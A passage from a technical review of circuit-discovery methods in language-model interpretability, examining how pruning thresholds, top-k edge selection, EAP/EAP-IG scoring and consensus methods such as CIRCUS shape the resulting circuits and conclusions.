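| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 | 0.043 |

Removing the first hundred or so nodes reduces completeness very little. After that, each deletion reduces it more, and the loss per node is about ten times as high in the last row as in the second. We would expect this from an algorithm that removes the least influential nodes first. But none of the four settings clearly separates the real circuit from the noise. An analyst could defend either 0.80 or 0.90, since moving from the first to the second makes the graph two and a half times as large but adds 0.13 to completeness.

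Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of default thresholds "arbitrary" and say they made it by hand, to preserve important paths while keeping graphs small enough to interpret. The size of a pruned graph therefore depends partly on how much a person can read.

With the default settings, pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, depending on prompt length, and lowers completeness by about 20%. If the surviving nodes were as densely connected as the rest, removing nine tenths of the nodes would leave about a hundredth of the edges. Edge pruning would then remove four fifths of those edges while losing only 2% of the edge score, so most edges between influential nodes would have to be very weak. This is some evidence that influence is concentrated, at least among the nodes and edges of these graphs.

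An analyst can also get a smaller graph by training the features so that fewer are active before pruning. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two approaches on GPT-2, using the replacement score as their measure. For a given final size, moderate pruning did better than either no pruning or very heavy pruning. They recommend training features so that five to ten times as many are active as the analyst wants in the final graph, then pruning the rest. The tenfold reduction in nodes under the default settings is at the upper end of that range.

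Even a pruned graph usually needs more work by hand before anyone can follow it. For example, given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". The published diagram has three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". To draw it, Ameisen and colleagues merged features with similar roles, such as three that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. They tried automatic clustering, but no method covered all the groupings they needed.

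The researchers also leave out parts that they consider necessary but boring, such as features for "this is a math problem" in a graph about addition. They intentionally don't measure whether the parts in a simplified diagram are sufficient. This second round of deletion has no threshold, so readers can't repeat it at a different setting. The completeness score describes the graph the algorithm produced, and the diagram in the paper may account for considerably less.

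### Building only the important part

Computing a full graph takes one backward pass (a calculation that runs from a target back through the model) for each active feature. Most of this computation is for nodes that pruning will delete. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues therefore use an adaptive method that never computes the low-ranked part of the graph.

The method starts by computing the incoming edges of the logits. It then estimates the influence of every node found so far, treating unexplored nodes as errors, and computes the incoming edges of the k most influential nodes. It uses these new edges to update the estimates and pick the next k nodes. It stops when it has explored a set number of nodes.

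In the small example, suppose the method can explore only two features. Exploring the logit reveals a, b and c, with influences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Exploring a gives t1 an estimate of 0.6, and exploring b raises t1's estimate to 0.75 and gives t2 an estimate of 0.15. The method then stops without exploring c, which would have raised t2's estimate to 0.25.

These estimates can be too low but never too high, because the shares are never negative and each newly explored node can only add paths. Early nodes that reach the output through many weak intermediates are the most likely to be underestimated, because the method may not explore enough of those intermediates. The analyst can't recover the missing edges by raising the pruning threshold afterwards, since the program never computed them. A larger graph requires more backward passes.

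### Does influence predict the effect of removing a feature?

Influence is useful for pruning only if nodes with low scores matter less. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on 20 prompts by ablating each feature in turn and measuring how much the model's output distribution changed. They compared this change with three possible predictors: the feature's influence, the weight of its direct edge to the logit, and its activation. Influence predicted the change best and activation worst, which supports counting indirect paths.

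In a second test, also averaged over 20 prompts, they ablated each feature and recorded how much the features downstream of it changed. The Spearman correlation between influence and the size of this change was 0.72. Spearman correlation compares two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In three examples they plotted, few pairs of features had a large influence but no effect, or a small influence but a large effect.

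Part of this agreement comes from how the experiments work. The interventions keep attention patterns fixed, as the graph does, so they can't detect effects that pass through changes in attention. For example, the word "National" has minimal influence in the acronym graph, and the researchers suspect that it mainly works by shaping attention. They also point out that, with attention fixed, an intervention is almost bound to confirm a direct edge between two features, since both measure the same linear effect. The experiments therefore mainly test whether effects carry on to later features as the graph predicts.

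The graph is least reliable for such knock-on effects. When the researchers made the same change to the real model and to the version of it that the graph describes, the effects one layer later were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction). The discrepancies grew substantially with each further layer. This is a concern for early nodes, whose influence may depend on several steps.

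In other experiments, setting a feature to zero often wasn't enough to change the prediction meaningfully, so the researchers had to set the feature to a negative multiple of its original value. They suspect that their interventions capture the mechanisms only incompletely, even when the features play the roles the graph suggests.

A correlation of 0.72 is good evidence that the ranking is broadly right, but much weaker evidence that the algorithm has correctly ordered two nodes just above and below the 80% line. The tests also remove features one at a time, whereas pruning deletes hundreds at once. Removing several features with similar roles could have a large effect even if removing any one of them has little.

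### What pruning cost in an image model

In an unpruned graph, the contributions to a node add up to its value, but pruning breaks this equality. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) measured how much is lost, after adapting attribution graphs to FLUX.1 schnell, a model that turns a text prompt into an image by removing noise over a few steps. Each graph explains the pre-activation of one feature at one position and one step. Before pruning, the contributions from earlier features, errors and inputs add up exactly to that pre-activation, apart from a constant.

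Computing these graphs in full takes too much processing, so Mazur and colleagues also build them adaptively, with at most 1,000 backward passes. This takes about 40 minutes on one H100, a high-end AI processor. At each pass they ignore edges below a fixed threshold, so they prune individual edges before pruning by cumulative influence. They fold the contributions of unexplored features into separate error nodes, which preserves nearly all of the sum.

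A typical graph for an image feature has about 10,000 nodes at this stage, because the same feature appears at many positions in the image. The researchers merge these copies by adding up their contributions. This preserves the total exactly, but a feature that contributes +3 at one position and −3 at another sums to zero, and a later ranking by influence can't recover it.

Pruning follows merging and uses the usual thresholds of 80% for nodes and 98% for edges. It ranks features and inputs separately for the text and image parts of the model, and exempts all error nodes. It leaves about 42% of the nodes and a tenth of the edges, and raises the mean relative error in the sum by about 4 percentage points.

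That is a small loss for removing nine in ten edges. But the reductions are much smaller than the tenfold and 500-fold reductions in language models, even with the same two thresholds. The exempt error nodes and the earlier merging probably explain some of the difference. Pruning at 80% and 98% can therefore remove very different proportions of two graphs.

The 4 points are also an average, and the error at a single node can be far larger when contributions cancel. In the earlier example with contributions of +5, −4 and +1, deleting the smallest removes a tenth of the absolute weight but halves the sum from 2 to 1.

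## What happens when the number of edges is fixed in advance?

Top-k selection keeps a number of edges, k, that the analyst chooses in advance, so the graph's size is not evidence about the model. The analyst must also decide whether the edges have to connect to one another and how to treat edges that work against the behaviour. The same scores and the same k give different circuits depending on these decisions.

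### Estimating every edge's effect at once

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP) as a fast substitute for activation patching. EAP averages its scores over many pairs of prompts, so the resulting circuit applies to a task rather than a single prediction.

The nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks, with no separate copy for each token position. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small. About 96% of them lead into attention heads, because each of the 144 heads has three separate inputs, each with an edge from every component in the earlier layers.

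Activation patching needs a forward pass for each edge. EAP estimates the effects of all the edges from two forward passes and one backward pass. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

score(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

where zᵤ is the output of u on the original prompt, z′ᵤ is its output on a corrupted prompt, and L is a loss, which here is the task measure with its sign reversed. The gradient ∇ᵥL gives the slope of the loss as the input to v changes. Multiplying it by the distance that patching would move that input gives an estimate of the change in loss. A positive score means that corrupting the edge would raise the loss, so the edge supports the behaviour. Syed and colleagues sort the edges by absolute score and keep the top k.

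Syed and colleagues found that EAP's estimates of patching effects correlated only weakly with the true effects (R² = 0.27) in a small model that completes Python docstrings, and tended to be about twice the true size. Even so, EAP recovered previously published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks.

Recovering the parts of a known circuit doesn't guarantee a circuit that works. Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the nodes in the published circuit for indirect object identification had a faithfulness of 0%.

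A flat gradient is one source of error. Suppose the loss depends on a single number z, and equals 1 − z when z is below 1, and 0 otherwise. If z is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching the edge raises the loss from 0 to 1. But the slope at z = 3 is zero, so EAP scores the edge at zero.

Hanna and colleagues' version, EAP-IG, uses a technique called integrated gradients to average the slope over several points between the two prompts. With five steps, the points in this example are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is −1 at the first point and 0 at the rest, so the average is −0.2, and multiplying by the change of −3 gives a score of 0.6. This is still too low, but it is now substantial. In a real model, EAP-IG takes the steps between the input embeddings of the two prompts, so five steps take about five times as long as plain EAP.

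On six tasks in GPT-2 Small, EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits, and sometimes much more so. EAP-IG scores also correlated above 0.8 with the true patching effects on every task. Yet EAP-IG didn't rank the full list of edges any better than EAP. It agreed better with true patching only among roughly the top 50 edges, which are the ones that matter when the circuit is limited to few edges.

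### Why the top k edges can lead nowhere

Suppose a graph has an input x, an output y and two components, m and n, and an analyst wants three edges.

| Edge | Absolute score | Top three | Top three after removing dead ends | Greedy search from y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x→m | 0.90 | kept | – | – |
| x→y | 0.30 | kept | kept | kept |
| x→n | 0.20 | kept | – | kept |
| n→y | 0.10 | – | – | kept |
| m→y | 0.05 | – | – | – |

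Two of the top three edges lead into m and n, but none leads out of either, so nothing that m or n computes can reach y. Removing these dead ends leaves only x→y, so the analyst gets one edge instead of the three requested and loses the highest-scoring edge in the graph.

Greedy search works backwards from the output and can only add edges that lead into a node already in the circuit. It starts with x→y, then adds n→y, which brings n into the circuit. The search can now add x→n, and it does so because that edge's score of 0.20 is higher than the 0.05 of m→y. All three selected edges lie on routes from x to y.

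Hanna and colleagues prefer greedy search because it gave more faithful circuits than taking the edges with the highest absolute scores. Taking the top edges often leaves nodes with no incoming or no outgoing edges. Even a node with outgoing edges is useless if it has no incoming ones, because all its inputs then come from the corrupted prompt and its output is the same as if it were outside the circuit.

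Searching back from the output ensures that every selected node has a path to the output, but some may have no path from the input. With k = 2, greedy search in the example would take x→y and n→y, leaving n with no incoming edge. The same problem occurred on a large scale when Hanna and colleagues tested subject-verb agreement, where a model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. At k = 100 and k = 200, removing disconnected nodes deleted EAP's entire circuit. At k = 1,000, it left 807 edges for EAP and 916 for EAP-IG.

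Greedy search and plain thresholding both had this problem, so the scores caused it. Unlike the other methods, EAP scored the edge from the input embeddings to the first feed-forward block too low, and that edge is essential for faithfulness on this task. These cases also show that k is only an upper limit on circuit size, so two circuits with the same nominal k can have quite different numbers of working edges.

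### What to do with edges that work against the behaviour

Some components lower a model's performance on a task. In GPT-2 Small, for example, Wang and colleagues found heads, which they called negative name movers, that lower the logit of the correct name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Edges from such heads tend to have negative scores, so ranking edges by signed score omits them, while ranking by absolute score can include them.

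Hanna and colleagues rank edges by absolute score. They acknowledge that signed scores would produce a circuit that performs the task better, but argue that the negative heads belong in it because these heads are a significant part of what the model does. That seems right if the aim is to explain the model rather than to find the parts that help with the task.

The choice also affects how a circuit scores on a benchmark. Suppose four edges contribute +3, +2, −1.5 and +0.5 to the gap between the logits of two answers. The gap is 4 in the full model and 0 when every edge is ablated.

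| Edges kept | Gap, signed ranking | Faithfulness | Gap, absolute ranking | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.25 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 1.38 | 3.5 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 4 | 1.00 |

The benchmark that Arad and colleagues describe summarises a series of circuits of different sizes with two measures. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and a constant faithfulness of 1, and lower is better.

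If the four sizes count equally, the signed ranking does better on CPR (1.09 against 0.97, where higher is better), and the absolute ranking does better on CMD (0.16 against 0.22, where lower is better). CPR rises when a circuit outperforms the full model, while CMD rises when a circuit performs either better or worse than the full model. The benchmark's own baseline therefore ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD.

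A circuit can have a high CPR without closely matching the full model. On indirect object identification in Gemma-2 2B, the baseline circuits have a CPR of 5.6, which means that, averaged over circuit sizes, they favour the right name more than five times as strongly as the full model does.

Both measures also give small circuits little weight if circuit size is measured on a linear scale. Six of the benchmark's nine sizes are at or below 5% of the graph, so they cover only a twentieth of the scale, but these are the sizes people can read. Hanna and colleagues, for example, were looking for circuits with 1–2% of the edges. A method could have an excellent CMD and still produce a poor circuit at the size an analyst wants to draw.

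In the absolute ranking above, moving from two edges to three lowers faithfulness from 1.25 to 0.88. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that, on individual prompts, the mismatch between circuit and model can rise and fall repeatedly as the circuit grows. The mismatch also varies greatly between prompts, even when each prompt has its own circuit of a fixed size. The paper attributes most poor values to how the measure interacts with the distribution of edge scores, not to missing important edges. So if two prompts have different faithfulness at the same k, the circuit with the worse value isn't necessarily less complete.

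Analysts sometimes replace the logit gap with KL divergence, which measures how far the model's whole output distribution has moved. KL divergence suits any task, but its gradient is zero on the uncorrupted prompt, so plain EAP can't use it, although EAP-IG can. It also measures the size of a change but not its direction. *Beyond Patching* (2026) warns that scoring edges with KL divergence can lead EAP-IG to omit components that have an important negative effect.

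On a task where the model names the category a word belongs to, Hanna and colleagues used EAP-IG with KL divergence to find a fully faithful circuit with 2,000 edges, while circuits built from true patching scores did worse. The EAP-IG circuit was one of their best results, but they too suspect that the method may have missed heads that work against the task.

### Changing the selection and keeping the scores

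Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores and tried to improve how edges are selected from them. They were motivated by the observation that the sign of an edge's score can change from one sample of the data to another. Across 10 samples, 9.1% of edges had both positive and negative scores on indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, as did 6.5% on multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba. Both percentages exclude edges with an average score very close to zero.

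Scores vary even more between individual prompts. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) finds that the standard deviation of an edge's exact patching effect is often about half its mean. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeds the mean. A fixed k makes this variation easy to overlook, because the procedure returns k edges even when the ranking is noisy.

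To filter out unstable edges, Nikankin and colleagues use bootstrapping. They draw 10 new datasets from the training data, with replacement, and score every edge on each one. If μ is an edge's mean score over the R datasets and σ is the standard deviation, they compute the interval

μ ± 1.96 σ / √R

and keep the edge if the whole interval lies beyond a fixed threshold on the positive or the negative side.

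This filter is more lenient than it looks. The spread of scores across bootstrap datasets already estimates the uncertainty in the mean, so dividing it by √R makes the interval too narrow, by a factor of about three when R is 10. If an edge has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the formula's interval runs from about 0.008 to 0.032, which excludes zero. Without the division, it runs from about −0.02 to 0.06. With the division, running more bootstrap rounds also shrinks the interval, although it adds no data.

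Their second change sets a minimum share of positive edges. Ranking by absolute score can select too many negative edges when k is small. For example, if four edges contribute +3, −2.5, +2 and +1.5, the full model's gap is 4, but the top two edges by absolute score give a gap of only 0.5. Requiring more than half of the selected edges to be positive would replace −2.5 with +2 and give a gap of 5. Nikankin and colleagues tune this share separately for each model and task.

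They also replace greedy search with integer linear programming, which finds the set of at most k edges with the highest total score in which every component in the circuit has at least one edge in and one edge out. In the graph with x, m, n and y, the best three edges are x→y, x→m and m→y, which total 1.25. Greedy search reaches only 0.60, because it can't take x→m until it has taken m→y, the weakest edge in the graph.

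Greedy circuits only gain edges as k rises, but circuits from integer programming can also lose them. In the same graph, the best choice for k = 1 is x→y. For k = 2 it is x→m and m→y, so x→y disappears, and it returns at k = 3. An analyst comparing the circuits at two sizes could mistake this change for a difference in what the model does.

For the test set, Nikankin and colleagues combined integer programming with a minimum share of positive edges for CMD, and with bootstrapping for CPR.

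| Model and task | CMD, greedy | CMD, new selection | CPR, greedy | CPR, new selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, indirect object | 0.0308 | 0.0294 | 2.49 | 2.51 |
| Qwen-2.5, indirect object | 0.0374 | 0.0370 | 2.27 | 2.51 |
| Gemma-2, indirect object | 0.0658 | 0.0760 | 5.62 | 5.45 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 0.1846 | 0.1820 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 0.0880 | 0.0907 | 1.88 | 1.91 |
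| Gemma-2, easy science questions | 0.0458 | 0.0451 | 1.91 | 1.89 |

The new selection method outperforms greedy search in eight of the twelve comparisons, mostly by small margins. On CMD, its gains are between 1% and 5%, while greedy search does better by 15% on indirect object identification in Gemma-2. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that their methods improve faithfulness. That holds for most of the comparisons, but the evidence for replacing greedy search in general is weak.

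Their results on the validation data help separate the effects of the three changes. Bootstrapping alone raised CPR in all six cases. It was much less reliable for CMD, which worsened from 0.03 to 0.28 on indirect object identification in Qwen-2.5. Adding the minimum share of positive edges to ordinary greedy search cut CMD from 0.041 to 0.022 on the same task in GPT-2 Small, but made it worse in three of the six cases.

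On the shared task's private test set, the same team's entry combined all three changes and had some of the lowest CMD scores. Arad and colleagues suggest that filtering out inconsistent components may regularise the circuit, stopping it from fitting quirks of the training data. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, the entry did worse than ordinary EAP-IG on CMD, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.14. On CPR for the same model and task, it beat EAP-IG by 1.22 to 1.05. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner overall and say the best method seems to depend on the measure.

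### Why higher total scores brought little extra faithfulness

Nikankin and colleagues report that in early experiments, integer programming maximised the total score significantly better than greedy search but hardly improved faithfulness. On the validation data, integer programming without the other two changes did worse than greedy search in seven of twelve comparisons. Their explanation is that EAP-IG scores differ too much from the true importance of the edges for an optimal selection to help.

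The graph with x, m, n and y shows how this can happen. In it, m has only one input and one output. Corrupting x→m makes m produce its corrupted output, and corrupting m→y feeds that same output to y, so the two interventions have the same effect. Accurate scores for the two edges would therefore be equal, so at least one of the scores 0.90 and 0.05 must be wrong.

EAP can produce such a pair if m responds steeply near its original input but gives almost the same output on both prompts. The score for m→y uses the actual change in m's output, while the score for x→m multiplies the steep slope by the whole change in m's input. The 0.05 is then probably closer to the truth, so integer programming would choose the route through m because of an overestimate, while greedy search would avoid that route. In general, the harder a procedure searches for high scores, the more it will choose edges whose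 scores are too high.

Adding up edge scores can also count the same effect more than once, even when each score is accurate. If a route has three edges and corrupting any one of them lowers the logit gap by 0.1, the route adds 0.3 to the total score but only 0.1 to the gap. Including longer routes can therefore raise a circuit's total score.

### Components that score low alone but matter together

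Scoring edges one at a time can also miss components that back one another up. Suppose four heads send the same signal, and any two of them are enough for the right answer. Corrupting any one head then changes nothing, so all four have a patching effect of zero. Top-k selection would discard all four, although the model fails without them. Better estimates of the individual effects wouldn't help, because the true effects are zero.

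*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) describes a less extreme case in GPT-2 Small. In the indirect object identification task, S-inhibition heads stop other heads from copying the repeated name, "John" in the usual example. These heads are critical for the task, but their individual EAP scores are low, and EAP dropped some of them when it kept only a small share of the edges.

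The researchers therefore use EAP only for a first pass that keeps many edges. They then apply a slower method called edge pruning, which gives every remaining edge a mask value between 0 and 1. It trains all the values together to keep the circuit's output close to the full model's while switching off most edges. In the example with four heads, switching off a third head would change the output, so training would push its mask value back up.

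With about 94% of edges removed, the hybrid method came close to edge pruning alone and took about half the time.

| Method | Logit gap in favour of the right name | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.13 | 4 seconds |
| Edge pruning | 3.48 | 2,921 seconds |
| Hybrid | 3.42 | 1,579 seconds |

The hybrid circuit kept four S-inhibition heads. This fits the idea that edges can matter jointly even when each scores low on its own, but Gu and colleagues tested only one task in one small model. They also didn't optimise the threshold for the first cut, which permanently removes any edge below that threshold, even one that matters jointly with others.

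One of the shared-task entries that Arad and colleagues describe used EAP-IG scores as starting values for edge pruning, so an edge with a low score started at a disadvantage but could still be selected. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, this method had a CPR of 2.37, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG alone, while both had a CMD of 0.03.

Another entry scored whole paths from input to output, which should help when edges matter only in combination. Its CMD was 0.02 on indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. On the same task in Qwen-2.5, its CMD was 0.57, not far from the 0.72 of random circuits, while EAP-IG scored 0.02.

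## How much do the picture and the conclusions change when the threshold moves?

Lowering a threshold on a fixed ranking, such as τ for an information flow route, can only add edges. Similarly, top-k selection at k = 200 keeps every edge it kept at k = 100. These graphs are nested, so two analysts with different settings disagree only about how many edges to keep. Other changes can replace some edges with others, so each analyst's graph contains edges the other's lacks.

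In a nested series, each edge's entry point is the strictest setting at which it appears. With top-k selection, the entry point is the edge's rank. In an information flow route, it depends on both the edge's own share and the rest of the path. If an edge with a share of 0.30 can reach the output only through an edge with a share of 0.02, it stays out until τ drops below 0.02.

### How a looser setting can remove an edge

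The node and edge thresholds of an attribution graph interact. Ameisen and colleagues' algorithm prunes the nodes first and then rescales and ranks the edges, so relaxing the node threshold changes the ranking to which the edge threshold applies.

Suppose a logit gets half of its input from feature a and half directly from token t1. Feature a gets 0.1 of its input from t1 and 0.9 from another token, t2. The influences are 0.55 for t1, 0.50 for a and 0.45 for t2, so a node threshold of 0.80 drops t2. Token t1 is then the only input to a in the pruned graph.

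| Edge | Score without t2 | Score with t2 |
|---|---|---|
| t1→logit | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| a→logit | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| t1→a | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| t2→a | – | 0.45 |

With an edge threshold of 95%, the stricter node setting keeps three edges, including t1→a. Relaxing the node threshold until t2 returns, while keeping the edge threshold at 95%, adds t2→a but removes t1→a, because the other three edges already account for 97% of the total.

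Changing the thresholds is most likely to add some nodes or edges while removing others when the node and edge thresholds move in opposite directions. A node threshold of 0.6 with an edge threshold of 0.99 keeps few nodes and nearly all the connections between them. A node threshold of 0.9 with an edge threshold of 0.95 keeps many more nodes but omits their weaker connections, so neither graph is likely to contain the other. Changing the score also breaks nesting, because it produces a new ranking.

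Researchers often compare graphs by Jaccard similarity, the number of edges two graphs share divided by the number that appear in either. This measure doesn't show whether one graph contains the other. If one graph has 200 edges and another has the same 200 plus 400 more, their similarity is 200/600, or 0.33. Two graphs of 400 edges that share 200 also have a similarity of 0.33. The first pair could come from applying two thresholds to a single ranking of edges, but in the second pair, half of each graph's edges are missing from the other.

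### Counting how often an edge survives

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, varied the thresholds deliberately, to find edges that don't depend on the analyst's choice. The method computes one attribution graph for a prompt, prunes it under B pairs of node and edge thresholds, and gives each edge a survival score:

s(e) = (number of settings that keep e) / B

Edges with a score of 1 form the consensus circuit. Parekh calls the other edges "contingent" if they survive at least half of the settings and "noise" if they don't.

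The idea comes from stability selection, which fits a statistical model to many random subsets of the data and keeps the variables it selects consistently. Under certain assumptions, this method limits the rate of false discoveries. CIRCUS has no such guarantee, as Parekh acknowledges, because a person picks the settings instead of drawing them at random. An edge's score also depends on which settings that person picks. An edge that appears only at node thresholds of 0.75 and above scores 2/3 with thresholds of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and 1 with thresholds of 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9.

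Parekh tested the method on 50 prompts with Google's Gemma-2-2B and 20 with Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. All were short factual completions, such as capitals, arithmetic and trivia. Across nine non-nested settings, the average pairwise Jaccard similarity was 0.33 for Gemma and 0.35 for Llama. Two analysts using different settings would typically agree on about a third of the edges that either drew.

The overlap of 0.33 is low partly because the settings include pairs that have opposite effects, chosen so that the graphs would differ. Graphs from more similar settings would overlap more, so the figure applies to these nine settings and not to attribution graphs in general.

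Parekh also reports that only 625 edges, 2.5% of those that appeared under any setting, survived every setting, while 73% survived fewer than half. These percentages come from only three settings, which appear to be nested, since an appendix gives the same 625 edges as the consensus of three nested settings. They therefore may not show that most of an attribution graph is an artefact of the threshold.

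If so, the survival score only records which of three graphs an edge first appears in. Edges in the strictest graph score 1, edges that enter with the middle graph score 2/3, and edges that enter with the loosest score 1/3. The percentages then imply that the three graphs had about 600, 7,000 and 25,000 edges. The "noise" is the set of edges found only in the loosest graph, and an analyst could add more by loosening that graph further.

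The consensus of nested settings is always the strictest graph, since an edge must be in all of them to count. Parekh recognises the general problem with nested settings and so recommends non-nested ones. One passage correctly describes the consensus as the strictest graph, but another calls it the loosest.

A larger experiment used 25 settings, combining each of five node thresholds with each of five edge thresholds, and the consensus shrank to roughly 180–265 edges. The consensus still can't be larger than the graph produced when both thresholds are strictest, because that setting is one of the 25. Edges that survived all 25 settings had about 70 times the average influence of edges that survived only one. This is roughly what we would expect, since both thresholds select for influence.

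### Does agreement between settings find a better circuit?

Parekh tested the consensus against two other sets with the same number of edges, both taken from the union of all the pruned graphs. One contained the most influential edges, and the other was chosen at random. Parekh compared the sets by "influence retained", defined as a subgraph's share of the total absolute edge weight.

| Model and settings | Consensus identical to one setting | Consensus beat the most influential edges | Consensus beat random edges |
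|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 3 nested | 50 of 50 prompts | 50 of 50 | 37 of 50 |
| Gemma, 5 non-nested | 3 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Gemma, 9 non-nested | 8 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 37 of 50 |
| Llama, 3 nested | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Llama, 5 non-nested | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Llama, 9 non-nested | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

With nine non-nested settings, the consensus usually beat the baselines and was seldom the same as any single pruned graph. But the consensus of the nested settings, which is just the strictest graph, did at least as well against both baselines on both models. With five settings on Gemma, the consensus beat random edges on only 20 of 50 prompts. The best single setting for each prompt, chosen with hindsight, beat the consensus on 44 of the 50 Gemma prompts and 14 of the 20 Llama prompts. So there is little evidence here that combining settings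 works better than choosing one strict setting.

The measure itself raises doubts. If weight and influence roughly agree, random edges shouldn't often hold more of the total weight than edges with far higher average influence. Parekh also credits the 625 consensus edges with 78% of the total influence and the contingent edges with 45%. These two groups don't overlap, so the figures can't both be shares of the same total.

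A patching test gives better evidence. Parekh replaced the activations of the consensus nodes with those from a prompt with a different answer, then measured how far the logits moved towards that answer. Over 20 prompts, the average shift was 19.4 for the consensus nodes, 6.8 for an equal number of random nodes and 1.6 for nodes with similar influence. Patching every node in the union gave the largest available shift, 34.2, and the consensus nodes produced 57% of that.

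The consensus nodes beat the nodes of similar influence on 17 of the 20 prompts. Parekh gives two p-values for the test, 0.0004 and 0.0026, but both are small, so the nodes do seem to matter. However, the summary of results lists this test under the three-setting analysis, so the consensus nodes may simply be the nodes of the strictest graph. The test also patches whole nodes, so it can't show whether the consensus has the right edges between them.

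The evidence is weaker for edges, where the Spearman correlation between an edge's survival score and the estimated effect of ablating it was only 0.29. Three settings allow only three scores, and the resulting ties tend to lower a rank correlation. Even so, a high survival score is a poor guide to how much removing the edge would change the output.

### A comparison that reverses

So far, moving the threshold has changed what an analyst sees. In one recent experiment, it changed the answer to the research question.

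Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, asked whether a model whose features look simpler also has smaller circuits. Elimadi continued training two copies of GPT-2 Small on a billion tokens, one with standard training and the other with adversarial training. In adversarial training, an algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to the token vectors to worsen the model's predictions, and the model learns to predict well despite them.

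Both versions still solved more than 99% of indirect object identification prompts. On this task, the adversarially trained model had 26% fewer active features at the relevant positions (1,196 versus 1,612).

Elimadi then scored all 32,491 edges of each model with EAP-IG, kept the k edges with the largest absolute scores, and measured the resulting circuit's faithfulness on 200 prompts. The table gives the smallest tested circuit that reached each faithfulness target.

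| Faithfulness target | Edges, standard training | Edges, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At a target of 70%, adversarial training seems to double the size of the circuit. At 80% or 85% it makes no difference, and at 95% it shrinks the circuit to an eighth of the size. The models, prompts and edge scores are the same at every target.

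The ratios are imprecise because they come from a coarse grid of circuit sizes. Elimadi doubled the size from 1 edge up to 512, then tested 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 edges and the full graph. An entry of 1,000 means that the curve crossed the target between 513 and 1,000 edges. The eightfold difference at 95% could therefore be anywhere from fourfold to sixteenfold, and the twofold difference at 70% could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly fourfold. Tied entries could also differ by nearly twofold.

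Elimadi argues that below 85%, neither subgraph reproduces the behaviour well enough to count as a circuit, so the 70% row compares two partial subgraphs. Some minimum is reasonable, because a graph that recovers a tenth of a behaviour explains very little of it. But nothing in the curves singles out 85%, and other researchers have accepted 80%. An analyst who wants a graph small enough to read may also have to accept a partial one.

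### What the full curve adds

Elimadi also published faithfulness at every size tested, which explains most of the pattern.

| Edges kept | Faithfulness, standard training | Faithfulness, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The standard model's faithfulness rises only from 0.87 to 0.91 between 1,000 and 8,000 edges, so a small change in the faithfulness target produces a large change in circuit size. Raising the target from 88% to 92% increases the standard model's circuit from 2,000 edges to 16,000, but the other model's only from 1,000 to 2,000. The fourfold gap in circuit size at a 90% target corresponds to a difference of just 4 percentage points in faithfulness when both circuits have 1,000 edges.

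The curves also fall in places, because some of the added edges work against the behaviour. The adversarially trained model reaches 0.97 at 2,000 edges, drops to 0.92 at 4,000, and rises to 0.98 at 8,000. Elimadi records 2,000, the first size that reaches the 95% target. Requiring every larger tested circuit to meet the target too raises the figure to 8,000. The standard model needs 16,000 edges under either rule, so the adversarially trained model's advantage falls from eightfold to twofold.

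Analysts who want to avoid choosing a target can summarise the whole curve by an area, as CPR and CMD do, but the result depends on the scale of the size axis. Elimadi uses a logarithmic scale, which gives equal weight to steps among small circuits and steps among large ones. On this scale, the standard model scores higher than the other model, 0.87 to 0.60 out of a possible 10.4. The ranking reverses on a linear scale, where the same published points give average faithfulness of about 0.94 for the standard model and 0.96 for the other.

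These areas also depend on how the edges are selected. In a separate check on scoring methods, Elimadi rebuilt the circuits with a greedy search that keeps them connected. This raised the EAP-IG area by 0.81, three times the gap between the two models.

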